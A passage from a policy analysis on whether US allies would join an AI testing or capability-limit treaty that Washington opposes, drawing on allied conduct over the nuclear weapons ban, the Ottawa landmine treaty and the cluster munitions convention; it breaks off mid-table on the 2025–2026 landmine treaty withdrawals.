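The argument from dependence also relies on the claim that the American guarantee is worth less than it used to be. Franklin (2026), writing in February, pointed to Trump's efforts to take over Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark. Franklin thought the resulting rift gave European governments more room to act as brokers on AI safety, partly because China would no longer see them as simply following the United States. They could impose mandatory rules on every model that operates in their territory and develop joint procedures for AI incidents. A president elected in 2028 might then accept rules that most other major countries had already adopted. Franklin admitted the argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope".

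The strongest objection is that fear of abandonment can also make an ally more obedient. Suppose ministers in Seoul believe there is a 95% chance that the United States would defend South Korea, and that joining an AI treaty would reduce it by one percentage point. If an erratic president lowers the starting figure to 60%, joining might reduce it by less than one point, because there is less protection to lose. But it might instead reduce it by ten points, because a president who is already half inclined to leave could use the treaty as a pretext. Ministers could be sure that joining would lose them little protection only if they had almost none left.

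Research on defence spending supports this objection. According to *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a National Interest summary of work by the political scientist Brian Blankenship, a protector can successfully press its allies to contribute more only if they believe it might abandon them and badly need its protection. In the early 1970s, when the Vietnam War had raised doubts about American reliability, West Germany and South Korea, both highly exposed to attack, responded by making the substantial defence efforts that Washington wanted.

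The effect may reverse in the longer run. Blankenship (2024) warns that allies that become more self-reliant also become more able to defy Washington. An ally that rearms out of fear may therefore obey for several years, until it no longer has to. Public opinion may move faster. In survey experiments, American threats to withdraw from NATO have made Europeans less willing to keep cooperating on defence within the alliance and more attracted to national autonomy. But the ministers who ratify treaties will also see the military plans.

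Spending more on defence is different from staying out of an AI treaty, but the allies seem to have behaved similarly on AI recently. Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica early, and the EU followed in late June 2026 after France initially objected. Brookings observes that the allies still join Washington's framework by default even as they grow more suspicious of the United States, at least while they have no framework of their own. This is what one would expect if mistrust had so far made the allies more cautious.

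### Where the two predictions differ

Those who expect the allies to join and those who expect them to stay out mostly agree that the allies dislike their dependence. They disagree on four questions:

1. **Does an AI treaty touch what Washington counts as defence?** If it does not, the allies' behaviour on climate and the criminal court is a better guide than their refusal of the nuclear ban. The answer may differ between a testing treaty and a capability-limit treaty, and it depends on whether armed forces are exempt.

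2. **Does Washington punish allies that defy it?** Selective defiance assumes that punishment outside defence is rare or bearable. The opposite prediction needs allied governments to expect a serious penalty, so it matters both what the United States has done in past disputes and whether this administration behaves like earlier ones.

3. **Does technology dependence bind harder than security dependence?** If the allies mainly fear losing American troops, they can join a treaty that has little to do with defence. If they mainly fear losing chips and models, keeping defence out of the treaty will not protect them, because Washington can retaliate in AI itself.

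4. **Does the allies' recent conduct show a change?** The declarations of 2026 suggest a greater willingness to disagree with Washington in public, while the rush into Pax Silica suggests the old habit of following it. Neither required an ally to accept a legal duty that the United States opposed.

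## Why NATO members, Japan and South Korea refused the nuclear ban

The clearest case of US allies refusing a treaty together is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a UN conference adopted in July 2017 and which took effect in January 2021. Its members promise never to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026). *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (Democracy Now!, 2026) lists NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia among the countries that have not joined.

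If these allies refused the nuclear ban because Washington told them to, they would probably also refuse an AI treaty it opposed. The case is much less relevant to AI if they refused because the ban would have ended a protection they wanted, since few AI rules would do that. American diplomats certainly applied pressure, but its effect varied greatly between countries.

### How the allies voted

The movement for a ban began with three conferences on the human consequences of nuclear war. Norway, a NATO member, hosted the first in 2013. The United States boycotted the first two. In early 2015 Austria circulated a non-binding document calling for a ban. Japan sponsors a UN resolution every year on eliminating nuclear weapons, yet it decided against supporting the Austrian document after Washington urged it not to, according to The Japan Times' *Because of U.S. nuclear umbrella, Japan not to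 support Austrian document* (2015).

In 2016 a UN working group met in Geneva to discuss next steps on nuclear disarmament. No nuclear-armed state attended, but umbrella states did and argued for gradual measures instead of a ban. On 19 August the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Weighs Nuclear Weapons Ban Talks* (2016). The same magazine's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* described most of the opponents as close US allies.

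About two months later, on 17 October, the US mission to NATO sent allies and partners a "non-paper", an unsigned, informal statement of its position. It asked them to vote against negotiations and "not to merely abstain", as quoted in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016). If talks began anyway, the United States wanted its allies to stay away, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2016), which obtained the document. The president at the time was Barack Obama, who had called for a world without nuclear weapons, so US pressure on allies over treaties is not unique to Trump.

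The General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a vote, approved the talks on 27 October by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions. Japan and South Korea voted no, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which abstained. The full Assembly confirmed the decision in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly confirms resolution to launch nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations* (2016). All three figures were lower in December, probably because fewer states took part rather than because many changed their minds.

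Washington and the Dutch parliament wanted the Dutch government to take opposite positions. In April 2016, after a citizens' petition, parliament passed a motion urging ministers to work actively for negotiations on a ban. Bert Koenders, then foreign minister, said he sincerely supported a ban but criticized the resolution, according to Reif. The government abstained, which neither Washington nor parliament had asked it to do.

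The Netherlands then became the only NATO member to join the negotiations. Hill (2021), in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes this largely to the parliamentary motion. The Dutch were also chairing a preparatory meeting for the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and needed to follow every disarmament process. On 7 July 2017 they insisted on a vote on the finished text and cast the only vote against it, with 122 in favour and Singapore abstaining. The delegation said the treaty was incompatible with the country's NATO obligations, had inadequate verification rules and undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

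The Dutch parliament got its government to join the talks but not to accept the resulting treaty. The government had ignored American requests to vote against holding the talks and to stay away from them, but neither step created any legal duty. It refused when joining the treaty would have required it to send home the American nuclear bombs stationed on Dutch soil.

### What the treaty would have stopped the allies doing

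American diplomats argued that a ban would interfere with the defence of Europe and Asia even if no nuclear-armed state joined it. According to the non-paper, which Hall (2016) quotes at length in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence*, at least nine of the provisions the working group had listed would directly affect American commitments to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Hall campaigned for the ban, but opponents of the ban describe the American argument in much the same way.

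That list was only a collection of suggestions, as the lawyer Dan Joyner pointed out in Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty*. The negotiators adopted some of them and dropped others, so the final text is a better guide to what an umbrella state would have had to give up:

| What an ally does now | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Hosts American nuclear weapons, as Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands do | Article 1 forbids members to allow any stationing of nuclear weapons on their territory, and Article 4 requires prompt removal |
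| Plans and trains for nuclear missions with the United States | Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans, including using or threatening to use nuclear weapons |
| Relies on the nuclear umbrella without hosting weapons | The same clause probably applies, since the ally encourages an American threat, though lawyers disagree |
| Lets nuclear-armed ships and aircraft pass through | No article bans transit by name, but a member could read the clause on assistance as covering it |
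| Fights alongside American forces with conventional weapons | The treaty allows this unless the operation supports a nuclear mission |

The rule on assistance matters most for Japan, South Korea and Canada, which host no American nuclear weapons. Japan has long had a policy of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons, so the ban on hosting would have changed little for it. But Japan also asks the United States to deter China and North Korea with nuclear weapons, which it could hardly keep doing as a member of the treaty.

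American diplomats also raised practical problems. The US Navy neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, which would make it hard for a treaty member to admit any American warship that might be carrying them. The United States could also have trouble sending nuclear-capable aircraft to reassure an ally. Hall gives the example of B-52 bombers flying over South Korea as a signal to North Korea.

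NATO sets nuclear policy in its Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France. The US non-paper warned that an ally that signed the ban might feel legally obliged to block all of NATO's nuclear cooperation, even if that ally had no nuclear role. Washington added that this could happen before the treaty took effect, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose. One country's signature could therefore have affected the protection of the others.

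Harries (2017), then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued in *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* that the main thing a ban could achieve was to weaken American deterrence, because activists can press governments in Washington, London and Berlin but not in Moscow or Beijing. Campaigners had asked how a treaty could be both useless and dangerous. Harries answered that it could fail to reduce Russian or Chinese arsenals while making American alliances less secure. On this view, Washington was right to press its allies to stay out.

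In *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), the Dutch peace organisation PAX replied to the American arguments. It pointed out that the NATO treaty does not mention nuclear weapons and that members have always set their own nuclear policies. Iceland, Denmark and Norway already restricted port visits by nuclear-capable warships, and members had changed their role in the Nuclear Planning Group before. PAX concluded that a member of the ban could still take part in NATO's general defence.

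Allies can refuse some nuclear tasks without leaving NATO, as PAX argues, but joining the ban goes further. Norway keeps nuclear weapons out of its ports but still wants the United States to deter Russia with them. Hill, a former NATO legal adviser, agrees that the alliance's founding treaty does not commit members to any particular means of defence. Hill adds, however, that heads of government have repeatedly endorsed NATO's nuclear policy for decades, so an ally could not drop it without consequences.

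The ban's members have since made the conflict plainer. They ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). If Germany joined, it would belong to a group that rejects the basis of German defence.

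### Sweden's change of course

Sweden is better evidence of the effect of pressure than any umbrella state, because its government wanted a ban. Sweden was not yet in NATO, though it had moved closer to the alliance out of concern about Russia. It voted for negotiations in 2016, took part in them, and voted for the treaty text in July 2017.

According to Swedish press reports later that summer, the US defence secretary, James Mattis, warned Sweden's defence minister that signing would damage military cooperation between the two countries. The government ordered an inquiry into the consequences of joining, which advised against it in January 2019. In July 2019 the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being.

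Wallström blamed defects in the treaty, including its relationship with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its lack of a clear definition of the weapons it covered. These were real objections, but Sweden had known about them when it voted for the text. Since then, the government had examined the consequences of joining more closely, and Washington had reportedly warned it that cooperation was at risk. These two influences are hard to separate, because an inquiry into the effects on defence would naturally cover an American warning.

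Switzerland, though neutral, also voted for the text in 2017 but later decided that joining was too risky. An official working group advised against joining in June 2018, partly because Switzerland might need help from nuclear-armed states or their allies if it were attacked. There are no reports of an American threat to Switzerland comparable to the one in the Swedish case.

Four other members of NATO's partnership programme, Austria, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Malta, had ratified the treaty by the time it took effect, according to Hill. Sweden had been deepening its military cooperation with the alliance, so it probably had more to lose than they did.

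### The letters of October 2020

The letters Washington sent in October 2020 cannot explain why its allies stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, because they went to countries that had already joined, although press coverage sometimes treats them as the reason. The Associated Press obtained one and reported its contents in *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, published in the Los Angeles Times. In the letter, Washington acknowledged each country's "sovereign right to ratify or accede" but called joining "a strategic error" and told the recipient to withdraw its ratification.

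At that point 47 states had ratified the treaty, which needed 50 ratifications to take effect. The passages that the Associated Press published contain a request and an argument, but no threat of a penalty. A State Department spokesman said that opposition to the treaty "has spanned across multiple administrations", according to the Washington Examiner's *US calls for UN members to ditch nuclear weapons ban*.

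The letters seem to have failed. Nobody has reported that any recipient withdrew, and the treaty reached its fiftieth ratification on 24 October, days after the letters became public. But most of the recipients did not depend on the United States for their defence. Their refusal to withdraw shows that a request alone has little effect on such countries, but it is weak evidence of what Seoul would do if it received the same letter about AI.

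### Observers

A state outside the treaty can attend its meetings as an observer, without voting or taking on any duties. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands did so at the first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. Germany said there that it could not join because the treaty would conflict with its NATO membership and nuclear deterrence. Germany, Norway and Belgium attended again in 2023. No NATO member observed the third meeting, in March 2025.

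The four countries first attended four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion cannot be the whole explanation for this retreat. By 2025 Trump was back in office, the allies were less sure of American protection, and Germany and Belgium had new governments or would soon have them. Snyder's theory of alliances would explain the absence as caution by allies who feared abandonment. A simpler explanation is that governments that felt less safe valued deterrence more and were less interested in attending a meeting of its critics.

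Japan has never observed a meeting of the nuclear ban treaty, despite appeals from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced on 24 November 2026 that it would not observe the review conference either. He said a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless nuclear-armed countries were involved, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*.

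Canada has used the same argument. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told parliament in 2017 that talks without the nuclear-armed states were of little use.

### Pressure or shared belief

The United States told its allies to refuse the nuclear ban treaty, but most of them also believed that nuclear weapons kept them safe. Either reason could have led them to refuse, so the refusals alone cannot show which one did. Suppose a German government would have refused in 95 cases out of 100 without American pressure and in 99 with it. Pressure would then have made the difference in only about 4 of every 99 refusals, however insistent American diplomats were.

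There is good evidence that the allies shared Washington's view of the ban. Most of the states that opposed negotiations in Geneva were US allies, and they did so two months before the non-paper. When the treaty opened for signature in September 2017, NATO members said in a joint statement that it would not reduce any arsenal and that it ignored the threat from North Korea. Every member had to agree to the wording. Allied opposition began under Obama and continued under Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again, although these presidents treated allies very differently.

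South Korea's refusal is the easiest to explain without US pressure. North Korea has nuclear weapons and regularly threatens the South, and polls have repeatedly found that most South Koreans favour acquiring their own. Joining the ban would probably have lost a South Korean government more support at home than in Washington.

There is also evidence that American pressure had some effect. Washington probably would not have asked allies to vote no instead of abstaining if it had been sure of their votes. Japan abstained in Geneva in August and voted no in New York in October. It may have considered a vote to open negotiations more serious than a vote on a report, but the no vote was what Washington wanted. Japan's decision on the Austrian document in 2015 also followed an American request. Pressure may therefore have moved Japan from doubt about the ban to open opposition, a smaller change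 than turning a supporter into an opponent.

Hall reports that US pressure had a stronger effect on some countries outside the nuclear umbrella. At least seven delegations that voted on the committee's other resolutions were missing for this one, and Hall watched the Afghan delegate leave the room just before the vote and return afterwards. Some states privately admitted that they did not want to risk their applications to join NATO. These accounts come from a campaigner and rest partly on private conversations, but pressure plausibly works best on a government that has no strong view of its own and wants something from Washington.

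Two treaty allies did join. Thailand ratified on the day the treaty opened for signature, and the Philippines signed that day and ratified in 2021. Both already belonged to a zone in which South-East Asian states had renounced nuclear weapons, and the Philippine constitution sets out a policy of keeping them off its territory. Joining therefore changed nothing in their defence arrangements. Washington did not end either alliance, and in 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases. (New Zealand also joined, but it had lost its American guarantee decades earlier.)

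The two South-East Asian cases suggest that an ally's decision depends more on what it would lose under the treaty itself than on having an alliance with the United States. They fit selective defiance well, since the allies that refused were those whose protection the treaty would have undermined. But two countries are a small sample, and Washington may have pressed them less because it had less at stake there.

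Public opinion makes it harder to claim that allied countries as a whole believed in deterrence. Most polls in Japan and in several of the European countries that host American nuclear bombs have found more people for joining the ban than against, although disarmament campaigners commissioned many of the European polls. Probably few respondents had considered what their country would have to give up. Norway's parliament asked its government to work towards a ban, and a majority of Dutch MPs wanted to end the Dutch nuclear role, according to PAX.

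None of this brought an umbrella state into the treaty. The main governing parties and defence ministries had long settled on deterrence, and voters who favoured the ban seldom chose a party because of it. If AI directly affects many voters' jobs or safety, a government may lose more support at home by refusing a popular AI treaty than it did by refusing the nuclear ban. The Dutch case shows how far parliamentary pressure alone can move a government on an issue that most voters do not put first.

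### What this predicts for each kind of AI agreement

On AI, the two motives would often conflict. NATO governments agreed with Washington that nuclear deterrence worked, but the leaders of Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have publicly asked for the international oversight of AI that Trump rejects. Their position on AI is therefore closer to Sweden's position on the nuclear ban between 2017 and 2019 than to Germany's. Sweden liked the treaty but valued its military cooperation with the United States, reportedly received a warning, and stayed out.

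Japan's refusal to support the Austrian document shows that an ally may avoid even a nonbinding text if Washington objects strongly enough. But that document directly challenged the nuclear umbrella. Allied leaders signed the September call on AI despite knowing Washington's position. They evidently treat AI oversight differently from nuclear weapons, at least when the commitments are nonbinding, so the nuclear case gives little reason to expect them to stop signing declarations of principles on AI.

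The allies' refusal of the nuclear ban is weak evidence that they would refuse an AI testing treaty, because outside tests of commercial models would leave the American security guarantee in place. The objection that a treaty is pointless without the leading powers is also weaker here, because members could require tests of any model sold in their own markets, whereas the nuclear ban gave its members no similar leverage over the American arsenal.

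Washington could still try to turn a testing treaty into a defence issue. If American forces and commercial customers use versions of the same model, US officials might argue that foreign evaluators would learn about military systems, or that an ally's ban on an untested model would hinder joint operations. A ban on "assisting" the development of untested models would strengthen their case, because an ally that hosted an American data centre or bought American military software might be in breach. The nuclear ban has no interoperability clause, which would protect allies from this kind of problem by letting members keep working militarily with non-members.

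Allies that boycott negotiations also lose the chance to fix such wording. The non-paper criticized suggestions that the allies could have tried to change, but only the Netherlands took part in writing the treaty. Allies' votes at the UN on opening negotiations, and whether they then attended, would therefore be early signs of how they would treat a testing treaty. Abstaining and then attending, as the Dutch did, would leave the final decision open. If an ally suddenly switched from abstaining to voting no after an American request, that would suggest that pressure was working, particularly if its government had earlier called for mandatory tests.

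The nuclear ban is a much better guide to a capability-limit treaty, and it suggests that allies would refuse to join. The treaty's export controls and chip monitoring would reach some hardware that American forces and intelligence agencies depend on. As with the nuclear ban, joining would itself disrupt cooperation with the United States before Washington had decided on any penalty. US officials could reuse Harries's 2017 argument that the treaty would weaken democracies while leaving China free to continue.

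Allied governments that thought American AI made them safer would then have both motives to refuse, as Germany did with the nuclear ban. Those that saw superintelligence as a threat to their survival would have a strong reason of their own to join. No umbrella state has had a comparable reason to accept the nuclear ban, because each thought itself safer with American nuclear weapons than without them.

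## Why most of the same allies joined the landmine treaty

Twenty years before they refused the nuclear ban, most of the same allies joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, another arms treaty that the United States stayed out of. It bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they may keep mines designed to stop vehicles. Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Japan signed in December 1997, less than three months after American negotiators gave up on the talks.

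The landmine treaty is the obvious precedent for allies joining an AI treaty without Washington, but joining it was less risky for them than it might seem. Although the United States wanted a different treaty, there is little sign that it asked its allies to refuse this one.

### What Washington wanted at Oslo

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to agree on a complete ban by the end of 1997. The next month the United States introduced a UN resolution urging a binding ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*. But Washington preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included Russia and China. It did not announce until August 1997 that it would join the final talks on the Canadian plan, in Oslo that September.

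Its delegation arrived with five demands and presented them as a single package, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Three of them mattered most:

- **An exception for Korea.** President Bill Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers only 27 miles from Seoul. Mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived.
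- **A delay of up to nine years.** The United States wanted time to develop alternatives before it gave up its mines.
- **A changed definition.** Some American anti-tank mines came in packs with small anti-personnel mines, which stopped enemy soldiers from removing them. The draft treaty allowed "anti-handling devices" fitted to an anti-tank mine, and Washington wanted the term to cover separate mines lying near it.

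Clinton complained in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997) that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems while banning the American ones. Other delegations thought the new definition the Americans wanted would legalise the weapon they had come to ban. One negotiator compared it to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow" (Velin, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, 1997). The Americans also wanted the right to leave the treaty if attacked.

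African states, some among the most heavily mined countries in the world, made up about a third of the full participants and insisted on an immediate ban without exceptions. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so the African group was large enough to stop any concession to Washington, though the chairman never held a vote. Delegates also argued privately that weakening the text for the United States would not bring in the other major holdouts, Russia and China, because they would not sign any clear ban.

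Several allies tried to keep the Americans in. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American demands, and Japan wanted members to be able to defer their obligations. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late at night to discuss dropping all of the demands except a long delay, which angered campaigners and the governments that most wanted a ban. On 16 September the American delegation asked for another 24 hours to find support. The next day its chief, Eric Newsom, announced that it had found none, according to RFE/RL (1997), and the conference approved the draft.

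The voting rules mattered because, if the talks had needed consensus, the United States could have blocked the text or prolonged the negotiations, leaving its allies with nothing to sign. Allies that wanted an AI treaty would face a similar choice between a forum where Washington has a veto and one where it can be outvoted.

### Which allies signed

Canada signed and ratified the treaty on 3 December 1997, the day it opened for signature (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Canada*). Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Japan also signed at the ceremony in Ottawa. In all, 122 countries signed that year. By 2000, the United States and Turkey were the only two of NATO's 19 members that had not banned the use of anti-personnel mines, as Human Rights Watch (2000) pointed out to embarrass Clinton.

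Turkey's reasons had little to do with Washington. Its delegation said at Oslo that the text ignored the security needs of some states, and Velin reported that nobody there expected Turkey to sign unless Greece did too. Greece signed in 1997 but waited to ratify until 2003, when the two rivals joined the treaty together.

South Korea went to Oslo only as an observer and has never joined the treaty. Its governments have pointed to the threat from North Korea, which was also central to the American case for an exception. The two countries' military plans are also closely linked. According to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, an American general would lead South Korean forces in a war under the joint command. It would therefore be awkward for either country to give up mines while the other planned to use them. Seoul's refusal suited Washington, but a government that expects a land invasion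 has reason enough to keep mines without any American request.

### How Japan changed its mind

Of the main signatories, Japan came closest to staying out. Its Defense Agency, now the defence ministry, held about a million anti-personnel mines and considered them essential. *Why Japan Signed the Mine Ban Treaty* (Adachi, 2005) explains that Japanese forces expected to fight only on their own territory, where an enemy could land on about 7,000 kilometres of sandy beach. In June 1997 Japan refused to sign the declaration that committed governments to the final talks. Its foreign minister, Yukihiko Ikeda, argued that a ban without Russia and the United States would not work.

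That argument no longer held after August, when Washington announced that it would attend the Oslo conference. Japan followed, and it kept supporting the exceptions Washington wanted even after the Americans had withdrawn, according to a member of Japan's parliament in For A Change. When the conference ended, Japanese officials cited the American refusal as a reason not to sign.

On 19 September 1997, eight days after becoming foreign minister in a cabinet reshuffle, Keizo Obuchi told reporters that it was "contradictory" for Japan to help clear mines in Cambodia while approving their use at home, according to The Japan Times' *Obuchi favors signing of land mine ban treaty* (1997). His ministry played this down as a personal view. But the prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, already doubted the military case for mines. He had asked the Defense Agency to show why Japan could not defend itself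 without them, and had not received a satisfactory answer.

In return for its agreement, the agency then demanded 7,000 more soldiers, more anti-aircraft missiles, 50 billion yen to develop alternative weapons, and a five-year delay before signing. Hashimoto and Obuchi could not accept this. By then 385 members of parliament, including seven former prime ministers, had signed a petition for a ban. In October the Nobel Peace Prize went to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, and the committee's chairman urged Japan by name to sign. On 21 October the head of the Defense Agency, Fumio Kyuma, who belonged to Obuchi's faction of the ruling party, gave way and kept only two requests, money for alternatives and consultation with the United States.

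Japan's consultation with Washington went smoothly. In early November, American and Japanese officials met in Tokyo and confirmed their shared view that the treaty did not cover mines held by foreign forces on a member's territory, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. land mines in Japan discussed before treaty's signing* (1997). On the eve of the ceremony, a spokesman said the Americans had "assured us that they would not object", according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Press Conference by the Press Secretary* (1997). In Ottawa, Obuchi called the decision "not an easy one" because it was so closely related to national defence, and said Japan had made it for humanitarian reasons, according to *Address by Mr. Keizo Obuchi* (1997).

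Adachi credits Japanese campaigners, backed by public opinion at home and abroad, with forcing the government to change policy. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the campaigners and their allies in parliament, who might stress their own part. Luck also helped, since the reshuffle replaced an opponent of the treaty with a supporter just as the negotiations ended.

Washington had not opposed Japan's signature, so signing was not strictly an act of defiance. Nobody knows whether Obuchi would have won the argument if the Americans had objected, but the Defense Agency would have had a much stronger case against signing. The episode suggests that a Japanese government considering an AI treaty would consult Washington before signing, and that an American promise not to object could be almost as useful as American membership.

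### Working with American forces after signing

Joining created a legal problem for countries whose armies train and fight alongside American ones. Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans, the same words that later appeared in the nuclear ban. For example, a Canadian officer on a joint staff might help plan an operation in which American troops laid mines. The treaty does not let states opt out of parts of the text through reservations, so governments issued statements about what they understood "assist" to mean.

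Canada attached such a statement to its ratification, declaring that "mere participation" in operations with states outside the treaty would not by itself count as assistance. Its armed forces then turned this into detailed orders, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009). Canadians may serve on a multinational staff but may not plan the use of mines, ask for mines even indirectly, or agree to rules of engagement that let the combined force use them. American troops under American command may still lay mines for their own national purposes.

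Allies drew the line in different places:

| Ally | Joint operations | American mines on its territory |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | May take part, but not plan for, request or authorise the use of mines | Considered transit legal |
| Britain | Similar to Canada, and may not guard or transport mines | Said American stocks were outside its jurisdiction |
| Germany | May take part, but tells partners that it expects them not to use mines | Said American stocks were outside its jurisdiction; considered transit legal |
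| Japan | Will not take part in planning or carrying out mine use | Said American stocks were outside its jurisdiction; considered transit legal |
| France | Refuses any rules of engagement that call for mines | Considered transit illegal |
| Norway | May shelter behind existing minefields but not strengthen them | American stocks gone by November 2002; considered transit legal |

The entries on transit come from Landmine Monitor's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002), a publication of the campaign against mines. Australia went further than any ally in the table by declaring that only "actual and direct physical participation" counted as assistance, so its soldiers could protect American troops laying mines. Brazil, which had no such alliance to protect, considered a joint operation illegal if a member gained a direct military benefit from another country's mines.

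Some governments stretched the treaty's text to let the United States keep mines in their countries. The treaty obliges a member to destroy all mines "under its jurisdiction or control", but Germany, Japan and Britain said that mines in American depots or ships on their territory were under neither. Other hosts interpreted the treaty more strictly. According to Landmine Monitor (2005), American mines left Spain in 1999 and Norway in 2002, and Italy announced their removal in 2000. Washington lost some storage sites because of a treaty it had not joined, but it continued to defend all three countries.

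In 2004 the chairs of a treaty committee proposed a common list of forbidden acts. Japan objected that "a certain degree of abstraction is indispensable" if states in different situations were to share one treaty. Germany also saw no merit in rules it knew it could not keep because of its agreements on stationed forces. Vague wording let both governments stay in the treaty without confronting the United States. But it also meant that a soldier who misjudged the meaning of "assist" could face prosecution at home, so Britain wrote protection for its troops into its own law.

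### Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention

The allies settled the question in advance when they negotiated the next weapons ban, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. The convention has an almost identical rule against assistance, but it also has an interoperability clause, Article 21, on relations with states outside the treaty.

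Article 21 requires members to encourage other states to join the convention, tell them about its obligations, and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Despite the general prohibitions, its third paragraph allows members and their personnel to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do what the convention forbids. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not develop, make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or "expressly request" their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

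British troops under fire may call for American air support, but they may not ask for cluster bombs if the choice of weapon is theirs alone. If the American commander chooses the weapon, the British troops break no rule by asking for help, even if the Americans drop cluster bombs. Critics consider this a loophole because it lets members benefit from a weapon they have pledged to oppose. Defenders say that without it, several allies would have stayed out of the treaty and kept their own stocks.

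The United States did not take part in the negotiations, but it publicly raised its concern about joint operations. In May 2008, while delegates were meeting in Dublin, State Department official Stephen Mull warned that the draft could stop American warships from joining allies in peacekeeping or disaster relief, because so many American units carried cluster munitions. Delegates adopted the text, including Article 21, about a week later. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan had argued for such a clause themselves, so Washington was pushing governments that mostly wanted the same thing.

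American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published also describe British officials discussing temporary permission for American cluster munitions on British territory after Britain joined. This is evidence of bargaining over the terms of membership. In 2016, by contrast, the United States asked NATO members to vote against even negotiating a nuclear ban.

Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, while South Korea stayed out again. Inter Press Service (2008) quoted the academic Andrew Horvat's view that cluster bombs were aggressive weapons and so were hard to reconcile with Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Article 21 removed hesitant allies' fear that joining would make it a crime to fight beside Americans. Drafters of an AI treaty could include a similar provision, although software that allied forces share is harder to separate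 than bombs.

### Why joining cost so little

Anti-personnel mines were replaceable. Clinton had ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea, so American officials could not easily argue to the Germans that no substitute was possible. Japan cancelled a planned mine purchase worth 680 million yen, according to Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, and its Defense Agency accepted giving up mines once it was promised money for other weapons. Except for South Korea, which did not sign, no ally relied on American mines for its safety the way umbrella states rely on American nuclear weapons.

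Allies that joined also kept the American security guarantee. The treaty did not require them to expel American troops or renounce American protection, and governments resolved most of the remaining conflicts by how they interpreted it. Weakening its commitment to Norway over a few depots of mines would have hurt Washington far more than losing the mines.

Many allies also joined at about the same time, and it is harder to punish nearly all of NATO plus Japan and Australia than to punish one government. The number of countries joining also influenced governments that were still undecided. Kyuma said in October 1997 that Japan had to accept the growth of public opinion at home and abroad, and Australia, Greece and Romania all announced that month that they would sign.

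Finally, the United States said it shared the treaty's goal, so allies could present signing as moving ahead of Washington rather than opposing it. Clinton had called for eliminating landmines in 1994, told reporters that he had "a lot of sympathy" with the countries at Oslo, and promised to keep working towards a world without landmines. Axworthy hoped that the measures Clinton announced would eventually bring the United States into line with the treaty.

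A testing treaty for AI would share several of these features. It need not affect the defence guarantee, and the 21 governments that signed the September call could ratify as a group. But the current president rejects the aim of such a treaty as well as its text, whereas Clinton never rejected the aim of the landmine treaty. In 1997 allies mainly gave up their own mines, but an AI testing treaty would mostly regulate American companies, so Washington would have a direct commercial reason to object. Germany and Japan declared American mines to be outside their jurisdiction, but an ally could not do the same with American models, because testing them would be the treaty's main purpose.

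### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five European members, all bordering Russia, have now left the treaty. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's prime minister took the same position in April.

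Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice:

| State | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|
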